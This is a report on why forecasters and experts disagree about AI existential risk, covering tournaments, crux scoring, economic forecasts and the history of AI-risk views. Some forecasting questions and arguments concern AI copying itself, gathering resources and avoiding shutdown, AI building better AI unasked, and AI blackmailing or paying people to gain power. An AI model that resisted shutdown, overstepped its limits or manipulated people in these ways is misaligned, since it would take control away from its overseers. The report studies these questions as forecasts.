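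The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the near future, though the experts sometimes expected advances somewhat sooner. For example, they expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, while the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute checked people's forecasts on the 38 tournament questions that had answers by the middle of that year. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. Both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

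This check gives no reason to trust one group's extinction estimate over the other's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the questions covered renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons as well as AI. Equal accuracy overall therefore doesn't establish that the groups were equally good at forecasting AI. Forecasting three years ahead is also very different from forecasting 2100. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for only 214 days.

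### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Alexander suspected that many people in the tournament had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Field's finding that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned is consistent with this. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested Alexander's suspicion with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

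The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics" from the tournament who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Over eight weeks the two sides debated online and in video calls, where each person had to summarise an opponent's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

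The participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilization or population that lasts at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

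Both sides could give a fair account of most of what the other believed, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't be the main reason they disagreed. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's best arguments left out one that the concerned group had included in its own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics had made the opposite argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

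### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the best of them.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a nearly perfect crux with two imaginary people. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They both think that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't. But Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their whole disagreement is about whether that growth will happen, so by 2030 they will agree about the risk.

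Real cruxes were much weaker. The best one for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Two participants, known by the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these answers:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
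| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would push them further apart, and a no would bring them closer together. To find out which effect is larger, we need a single probability of a yes. Rosenberg and colleagues blend the two forecasts by turning them into odds (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no), multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. Blake's odds are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460, so the blended odds are 0.285, which is a probability of 22.2%. The gap they can expect to have when the answer comes in is therefore:

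0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

This is one point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a move from 15% to 18%. On that scale, resolving the crux removes 5.35% of the disagreement, and 5.35% of 22.7 points is 1.2.

The 22.7 points are the gap between Blake and Yael, not an average gap between the groups. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, they were the pair for whom this crux had the median score. The crux did much better for some other pairs, and removed 23% of the disagreement between a sceptic called Flint and a concerned participant called Riley.

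The expected gap shrinks because the score blends Yael's probability of a yes with Blake's, which is lower. If we used only Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points, because Yael's present estimate of the risk is already the average of what they would think after a yes and after a no. A question therefore scores well when people disagree about the answer and the answer would change somebody's mind about the risk, so timing has to meet both conditions to be a good crux.

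### Timing as a crux

Both groups expected AI to reach roughly human level this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Assuming catastrophe requires such AI, becoming certain that it was coming would raise the sceptics' risk estimate from 0.12% to about 0.13% and the concerned group's from 20% to about 23%. Nearly all of the gap between their estimates therefore comes from disagreement about how likely catastrophe is if such AI is developed.

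They disagreed much more about how fast AI would change the world. The table gives the median answers to some of the questions related to speed. The first question had a deadline of 2070, and the others had a deadline of 2030.

| Event | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year | 43% | 26% / 20% | 2% | 0.5% / 0.1% |
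| US economy grows at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 30% / 21% | 2% | 0.21% / 0.1% |
| Enforced international agreements pause AI research for at least six months | 5% | 9% / 22% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.1% |

The first row closely resembles Alice and Bob's situation, since the concerned participants gave explosive growth a 43% chance and the sceptics gave it 2%. But unlike Alice and Bob, the two groups also disagreed about what such growth would mean. If it happened, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 26% and the median sceptic at 0.5%.

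Ten of the 22 people thought explosive growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Both groups were split. Those who became less worried tended to reason that if the economy was growing at 15% a year and everyone was still alive, people must have found a way to control very capable AI.

Most participants therefore treated an event as evidence about what kind of world they were in, and did not try to isolate its effect. The same is true of the last row. The concerned group's risk estimate is less than half as high if there is a pause, but six months of extra research can hardly account for all of that. The estimate is also lower because governments that can agree on a pause and enforce it are taking the danger seriously.

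Some participants did say that an earlier arrival of AGI would itself be more dangerous. Xander, one of the concerned participants, would add ten percentage points if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, because that would mean shorter timelines. Riley agreed that timelines would be shorter, but thought the finding would also make a good policy response more likely, and didn't know which effect was larger.

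The sceptics thought AI more likely to solve novel mathematical problems than the concerned group did. If AI solved them, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would hardly change, and the median concerned participant would be slightly less worried than if it failed.

Low scores don't prove that nothing could change the sceptics' minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance to later raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already comes to 0.1%. So sceptics must think any event that would greatly alarm them is unlikely. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found the dangerous capabilities, but the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance.

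The most informative near-term question for each group was whether its own allies would change their minds. If, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would move to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Participants probably expect their allies to change their minds only for good reasons. But trusting the same authorities, like reading the same arguments, could lead people to share views on both timing and risk.

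### The next thousand years

The groups came closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. Besides extinction, these included AI causing the population to fall by half, or causing average life satisfaction to fall below 4 on the ten-point ladder. The median chances of at least one such outcome were:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
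| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The medians need not add up.)

The concerned group's and the sceptics' estimates were much closer for a wider range of disasters over a thousand years than for existential catastrophe by 2100. Because both the range of disasters and the period changed, this does not show that the groups disagree only about when the danger will come. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. Widening the range of disasters, with the same end date, reduces the ratio to less than five, and extending the period to a thousand years then reduces it to 1.3. Most of the fall in the ratio therefore comes from counting milder disasters. In percentage points, however, the wider range increases the gap from 20 to 27, and the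 longer period then reduces it to 10.

The sceptics seem to think extinction is much less likely than the concerned group does. Their median probability that AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, compared with 12% for the concerned group. But they gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI.

The two groups disagreed more about the timing of a later stage, when AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future and has at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said never. The sceptics expected AI to surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100, but to take centuries more to displace them, if it ever did.

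One of the sceptics' reasons was that many important tasks might still need people even after AI could do most cognitive work, much as happened with self-driving cars. Another was that physical skills, which AI would need to gain control of resources, might take machines much longer to learn than intellectual ones. They also thought that AI might run out of useful training data, and that people might choose not to use it widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

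The concerned group expected recursive self-improvement to make the next step quick. They thought AI would not need robots, because it could act through computer systems, or pay or blackmail people to act for it.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that timelines are an important driver of the disagreement, particularly timelines for AI that is more advanced than humans in every relevant domain. In this report's terms, this is closer to a disagreement about takeoff speed than about the date of AGI. But the answers don't depend only on speed, because someone who thinks people will keep AI under control will give a late date for AI displacing humans, or say never, however quickly they expect the technology to improve. The 405-year gap is therefore partly a result of the disagreement about danger, not simply its cause.

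### Starting assumptions and the burden of proof

The groups also reasoned from different precedents. The sceptics argued that the world usually changes slowly, so sudden extinction is unlikely. The concerned participants looked at what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. For example, many large mammals died out on most continents after humans appeared. On that view, the outlook for people is bad once AI is much more capable than they are.

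The sceptics also stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places. This is part of the disagreement but not the largest part. Asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic said 1%, about ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe. The median concerned participant still said 32%.

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the burden of proof might explain this difference. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, and no technology has ever killed everyone. Sceptics can cite that record, but anyone who expects the future to be different has to explain why, probably in several steps.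 The concerned group may therefore rely on such arguments without having any special liking for them.

Another reader accepted this explanation but thought it gave the concerned group little comfort, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when people have no choice but to make them. This reader thought it a very bad sign that the arguments had not persuaded people chosen for their forecasting records, and would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to 1% or 2%. But a good record on questions that close within a year or two may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away, and superforecasters did no better than the experts overall in the accuracy check.

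The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, which limits how far these explanations generalise. They looked for people who put the risk below 1% or above 10%, so those in between were probably underrepresented. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might have quite different cruxes, including timing. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the concerned participants were all domain experts. Differences between the two professions, or between the social circles the organisers recruited from, could be mistaken for causes of the disagreement about AI.

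### Economists and the pace of AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used a larger group of people to study a similar question about the economy: whether forecasters disagree because they expect AI to improve at different speeds, or because they expect equally capable AI to have different economic effects. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that disagreement about AI and growth is mostly about how fast AI will improve.

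In a survey run between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The scenarios were much like LEAP's. Respondents also forecast the US economy, both overall and under each scenario. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. The median economist expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year in the late 2020s, or 3.3% a year if AI progress is rapid.

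To separate the two kinds of disagreement, Karger and colleagues use a variance decomposition. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean. Their illustration has two imaginary forecasters, A and B, and combines the slow and moderate scenarios into one:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

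Each growth figure is the middle of a range, because A and B are also unsure what will happen within a scenario. One way to get a growth rate is to choose A or B at random, choose a scenario using that person's probabilities, and draw a rate from that person's range for the scenario. Over many draws, the growth rates have a variance of about 6.05. The task is to find how much of this variance comes from disagreement about pace.

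Start by giving A and B the same view of AI's effects. Averaging their forecasts, with more weight for the person who thinks a scenario more likely, gives growth of 7.6% if progress is rapid and 2.24% otherwise. Now let them keep their own views about pace:

A expects 0.4 × 7.6 + 0.6 × 2.24 = 4.38%

B expects 0.1 × 7.6 + 0.9 × 2.24 = 2.78%

They are 1.6 points apart, so each is 0.8 points from the middle, and the variance is 0.8², or about 0.65, which is 11% of the total. Disagreement about effects, meaning the spread between A's and B's forecasts within the same scenario (8% versus 6%, and 2% versus 2.4%), accounts for only 3%. The rest is each person's own uncertainty. A and B therefore disagree mainly about pace, as Cunningham would expect.

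The real economists showed the opposite pattern:

| Source of variance in growth forecasts | A and B | Economists, for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 11% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |

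Disagreement about AI's effects was about 50 times as large as disagreement about its pace. Disagreement about effects was also far larger than disagreement about pace in the forecasts for 2050 and among people who work on AI. But most of the variance came from forecasters' uncertainty about their own answers, which would remain even if they agreed with each other.

The economists disagreed about how fast AI will improve. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The figure for pace is only 0.3% because they thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. Raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% therefore raises expected growth by only about 0.13 points. For A and B, rapid progress adds more than five points, so the same disagreement would matter far more.

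Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about the pace of AI progress. The economists differed a lot over how likely the slow scenario is, and the method counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects. This is probably a minor problem, since the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. A similar problem with the 2050 forecasts is harder to dismiss. The scenarios describe AI only in 2030, so two people who both assume rapid progress until then may imagine very different AI in 2050.

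Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different systems even within the same scenario, and that their sample may not include those who expect the most extreme progress. They are the people most likely to fit Cunningham's account. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, which displayed historical data prominently and so may have kept forecasts close to past growth rates. Even so, a separate comparison supports the main result. In February 2026, LEAP's respondents gave rapid progress a higher probability than this survey's respondents did, but made much the same economic forecasts.

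Forecasts of economic growth are an imperfect proxy for forecasts of catastrophe. Economists can draw on decades of growth figures, and their main reasons for expecting modest effects, such as the slow adoption of new technology, have little bearing on whether AI would try to seize power. The pace of AI progress might matter more for catastrophe, since LEAP's median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. With those figures, raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% would add about one percentage point to the risk. Even someone certain of slow progress and someone certain of rapid progress would differ by only eight points, less than half the gap that remained between the sceptics and the concerned after two months of argument.

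## How these beliefs have been combined since the 1990s

In the 1990s, some of the people who expected superintelligence soonest wanted it even sooner. Many people who expect AGI soon now fear it. Writers since the 1990s have also combined beliefs about risk, timelines and the value of AI progress in several other ways. Over about six years, one of these writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, went from wanting superintelligence as soon as possible to fearing it.

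### Early dates and enthusiasm

In *The Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He asked whether people could avoid this and, if not, whether they could guide it. Enthusiasts adopted his word "Singularity" for the creation of superhuman intelligence.

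Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, gave readers of *Sites*, a short online announcement, an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

The next year he tried to prove that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He later reconstructed the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, warning that he didn't fully trust his memory of it. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can't affect any decision. If life does have a meaning, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so people need a superintelligence to find it. His reply to the objection that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity was that either doing so is right, or nothing is right or wrong and the objection has no force.

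Yudkowsky later came to think that this argument had more flaws than he could count. The most important flaw for AI risk is the assumption that any mind that discovered a moral truth would act on it. If that assumption is false, a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "right" and do something else.

In 1997 or 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky joined a debate about molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, and concluded that attackers would have the advantage over defenders and that intelligent life might not survive. As he recalls in *Raised in Technophilia*, he at first kept his plan to build AI as fast as possible, but for a new reason: AI had to arrive before nanotechnology did.

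Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI and said 2005 would be better. These dates were his estimate of the deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not of when such an AI was most likely to arrive. To meet the deadline, he wanted an open-source project and a new AI industry, and he was prepared to oppose or evade attempts to regulate AI. He saw a large background risk from nanotechnology and hardly any transition risk from AI, so his fear of extinction made him want to build AI sooner. Survey researchers who asked him only for the probability of human extinction would have classified him as worried.

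The inventor Ray Kurzweil also accepted that the dangers were real. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that scientists should give up research on self-replicating technologies. Field later used the essay as one of the warnings in his reading experiment. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that he shared Joy's concerns and had helped bring them to Joy's attention. He thought they disagreed only about how much research to give up.

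Kurzweil would accept narrow bans, such as one on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He opposed abandoning whole fields because people with cancer were waiting for treatments, and because a ban would drive research underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, since the damage they did was worth less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers. People survive computer viruses and can then improve their defences, which they could not do after an extinction. Kurzweil answered this kind of objection by arguing that people would respond far more intensely to a deadly threat than to a nuisance.

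Others rejected Joy's proposal more bluntly. Max More, a leading transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to overcome human limits), called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). Kurzweil came to describe developing defences as a race with "no alternative", according to the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003).

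Kurzweil has hardly changed his predicted dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, by convincing people in conversation that it was human, by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces the 2045 date largely to an extrapolation of computer hardware. In 2024 he told the radio programme Science Friday that he was keeping both dates, though he thought a machine would probably pass the test before 2029.

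### Yudkowsky's reversal

In late 2002 Yudkowsky concluded that his 1997 proposals, so far as they made sense at all, would have killed everyone. He described this change of mind in a 2008 essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. By 2001 he already knew that someone would have to make a superintelligence friendly, but he carried on because he didn't really believe the project could fail. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people and still doesn't wear a seat belt.

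He does not mention in his account any change in when he expected superintelligence. In December 2002 he was still writing that "Moore's Law goes on ticking", a reference to the steady improvement of computer chips. He changed the standard a project had to meet. He used to argue that a developer who stopped to work on safety would lose to rivals who didn't care about it. He now thought developers should be judged against the difficulty of the problem rather than against each other, since even the best project could get it wrong and kill everyone. His new rule was not to proceed until he knew it was safe.

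A commenter on the essay objected that researchers who worked on friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. Amodei later made a version of this argument, claiming that extra time in 2023 would have achieved little. The commenter also thought that a team that solved friendliness first would probably lose the race, because friendliness would take longer to solve than AGI. Another reader replied that there was no point in arriving sooner with a plan that didn't lead to a good outcome.

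Yudkowsky did not turn against technology in general. In 2008 he still thought that regulators usually erred on the side of caution, and cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year and caused at least 20,000. He had come to see AI as an exception because a mistake with it could be irreversible.

The early part of this story is well supported because the 1999 plan survives. The evidence for the reversal is mostly his own recollection six years later, in a series of essays meant to teach readers how to reason. Some scholars describe the wider shift from optimism to fear differently. In a working paper on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, Gleiberman interprets the shift as a strategy to replace transhumanist optimism with talk of safety while still promoting the same technologies.

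That fits one part of Yudkowsky's history, since he still intended to build a superintelligence after 2002 and had changed the order of work. But a strategy to promote AI is a poor explanation for why he stopped trying to build it, which by his account lowered his status among AGI researchers. His history also can't show how transhumanism as a whole changed, and transhumanists never shared a single view. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, found three distinct pictures of the future in mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards. Taillandier's *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* covers transhumanist visions ranging from utopia to catastrophe.

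### Bostrom and a danger without a date

In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that his argument about the danger of superintelligence did not depend on AI being close to a breakthrough, or on anyone being able to predict when one would come. He thought superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive this century. Most of the book is about what would happen after that and how people could keep control.

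A distant danger can still be urgent if the solution takes a long time. Suppose AGI is 50 years away and learning to control it will take 40. Researchers could then wait at most ten years before starting, and they wouldn't know in advance when those ten years would end. Newspaper writers who tried to refute Bostrom by listing what AI couldn't yet do missed this point.

Bostrom's book shows that people could take AI risk seriously, and fund work on it, without expecting AGI soon. Elon Musk, who had publicly endorsed Bostrom's concerns, soon gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe.

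### Shorter timelines and public concern after 2020

Specialists were already worried about AI risk before most of the public had heard of it. A year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. It asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median of the 44 answers was 30%. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%. The lower figure isn't evidence that worry fell, because Bensinger's question covered a wider range of outcomes and went to different people, but there is also no sign in these results that specialists became much more worried as AGI came to look closer.

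AI researchers in general did not become much more worried either, although between 2022 and 2023 their forecasts for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved much earlier. The biggest change was that many more people were talking about the danger, for instance in the May 2023 statement on extinction risk.

Money may have helped draw public attention to these ideas. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) points to the large sums that Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund. These grants paid for organisations, research and media that spread the ideas. But Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and most of the public attention came afterwards. The grants could have had delayed effects, but the releases of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 are the simpler explanation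 for that attention.

Chatbots that could pass professional exams explain why belief in short AGI timelines and concern about AI risk became public together, without either having to cause the other. Their performance was evidence that AGI might be near, and it gave people who had worried about AI for years a concrete example to cite.

### Who joins the field

Critics of the summit survey pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away have little reason to work on its dangers. The field will therefore consist mainly of people with shorter timelines, even if nobody changes their mind after joining.

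The best data come from Field's survey. Besides the item about AGI being too far away to worry about, Field asked whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which more directly measures how near respondents think it is. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was 3.57 among safety researchers, 2.40 among academics and 2.29 among people in industry. The gap is large, but the safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people, since all nine published averages for that group are multiples of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers Field surveyed had also taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship.

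The gap may also exist because people join first and acquire the beliefs later. Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who wants to work ethically, joins a student group to find like-minded people, reads *Superintelligence* there, and eventually chooses a career in AI safety. They think many real careers have gone roughly this way. To find out whether joining or the belief more often comes first, someone would have to ask students about their timelines before they join and again some years later, but Field asked everyone at one time.

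### Forums, funders and employers

Ahmed and colleagues carried out the main sociological study of how the AI safety community holds together. They examined its online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to warn that a close network that relies heavily on trust and reputation could become a monoculture. It proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check their claims.

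Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. Short timelines could strengthen that habit, because someone who expects AGI in three years has little patience for a journal that takes a year to publish a paper.

These accounts are good evidence that beliefs could spread through the community as a package, but they don't measure whether anyone's probabilities changed as a result. Two other sources suggest that people in the field hold these beliefs together less consistently than the accounts imply. Answers to Bensinger's question ranged from 2% to 96%. One respondent gave humanity about a 94% chance of achieving AGI and put the risk at 2%, so even within the field a person could be nearly sure of AGI and think the risk was low. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on one researcher's interviews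 with 17 AI safety experts, reports more opposition to the standard views than expected.

Safety researchers agreed less about the risk than one insider had expected. In 2017 Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's organisation), predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of permanent, drastic loss from unsolved technical safety problems. When he asked a similar question in 2021, 11 of the 19 people who qualified (58%) put the chance above 10%. Some researchers may have changed their minds in between.

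Bensinger did not ask about timing, so his respondents could have disagreed about risk and still shared a timeline. The summit's results seem to fit that pattern, since attendees gave similar dates for AGI but very different risk estimates. If beliefs spread through networks, beliefs about dates seem to have spread more successfully than beliefs about the probability of disaster. Attendees may also have agreed about dates because they had all seen the same recent progress, which is much better evidence about speed than about whether a superintelligence would be safe.

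Trust in particular people could also lead others to hold these beliefs together. The post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* set off a long argument about how much weight others should give to Yudkowsky's estimates. Its author later decided that a second version should either defend the overall claim about deference more explicitly or drop it. The argument shows that some members of the community worry about people adopting beliefs out of deference, but not how common this is.

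Employers may select for beliefs too. After three people left a forecasting organisation to found a startup, *casebash's Shortform* urged such organisations to be more careful about whom they hire. The post says that a range of views helps to counter bias, but that this works only if people who are less worried about AI don't use what they learn to speed up its development. An organisation that followed this advice might end up with staff who agree about risk, whatever the evidence. The advice is one participant's opinion, and nobody has measured how often employers act on it.

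### Incentives at AI companies

A company that promises AGI soon can attract investors and staff, so its employees have a reason to predict fast progress and perhaps to believe in it. In 2008, Yudkowsky described this pressure on AGI developers who had raised venture capital by promising returns within five years. He thought they could easily imagine running out of money or losing to a rival, but that killing everyone by mistake did not seem real to them. He also thought researchers lost status if they admitted they weren't ready to build anything. If he was right, the same incentives would shorten people's timelines and lower their estimates of the risk.

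The little data available doesn't show the first effect. In Field's data, people in industry were no more confident than academics that existing methods can produce AGI. The industry group probably had 14 people, since its averages are all multiples of 1/14, and it included anyone who worked on machine learning at any company. LEAP's sample is better, and its members from the AI industry gave forecasts much like the other experts'.

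That is evidence against a strong bias across the industry. We can infer little from it about founders and executives, who have the most to gain from optimism and whose predictions get the most attention. If they do predict faster progress than other people, they may have good reason to, because they see new models months before the public does. People who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to found a company to build it. Nonprofits that raise money to prevent a catastrophe have an incentive too, to describe it as near and likely.

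### Labels

Calling someone a "doomer" or an "accelerationist" turns their estimate into membership of a side. They may then adopt that side's other opinions and find it embarrassing to change their mind. Field remarks that online debate has begun to turn tribal in this way, but his survey did not measure it.

Group loyalty could explain the two worldviews Field found, but so could ordinary reasoning, since people who are sure an AI's off switch will work have less reason to fear it. Field suggests that defensiveness may be one reason his reading experiment barely changed opinions, though the passages may simply have been too short.

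A better test of loyalty is whether people on one side also share opinions that don't follow from their main belief. Field asked whether people agreed that some AIs might have a welfare of their own that people should care about. The answers had little connection with the other beliefs, which is evidence that these opinions don't all come as a package. The safety researchers agreed more than the others, by about a point on the five-point scale, but there were probably only seven of them.

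The most detailed testimony about group identity is Yudkowsky's, and it concerns optimists. He grew up believing that scientists and engineers had brought about nearly every improvement in human life, despite opposition from people who feared what they didn't understand. His father used to say that under present rules the government would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry. When Yudkowsky first had doubts about racing ahead, any retreat felt like joining the people who look wise by saying that technology has risks as well as benefits. He thinks this made it harder to change his mind.

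## Models that weigh growth and the long-run future against extinction risk

Yudkowsky turned against racing to build superintelligence without calculating how much would be lost by delaying it. In 2003 Bostrom calculated this loss for humanity as a whole, including everyone who might live in the far future. He found that it was enormous, but still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Economists have since asked how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth, and whether slower growth reduces that risk at all.

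### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

In his astronomical waste argument, Bostrom assumes that the local supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people at once. If each lives for about a century, every second's delay in settling it would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom argued that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing extinction risk ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the good lives they could support, while extinction loses all of them. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% of the total, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years. He therefore judged a reduction of one percentage point to be worth a delay of more than ten million years.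 By the same arithmetic, delaying AGI by ten years would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

This argument does not always favor slowing AI down. On the impersonal view, whether a delay is good depends almost entirely on whether it raises or lowers the total risk. Someone who accepts the argument should want superintelligence sooner if they think that ten more years without it would make humanity slightly more likely to die in an engineered pandemic.

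The ten million years also depend on humanity lasting a very long time after surviving the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad challenged this kind of reasoning and found, according to a summary by Riley Harris, that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction in every century. It can then expect to survive four more centuries on average, and cutting this century's risk to 19% adds only five years. If the risk is 1% in every century, humanity can expect to survive 99 more centuries, and removing this century's 1% adds a hundred years.

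So a high P(doom) makes safety overwhelmingly important only for someone who also expects the danger to pass. McAleese hopes it will pass once an aligned superintelligence exists.

### Whether an extra year of progress has lasting value

Faster progress also makes people richer and healthier. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2014 that this benefit fades. Progress can't continue at today's pace for millions of years, and once people have discovered most of what is useful, they will be hardly any better off if their ancestors got there a year earlier. People who live through faster progress still gain from it, but on this view the far future depends on which kinds of progress come first, such as whether safety research stays ahead of AI.

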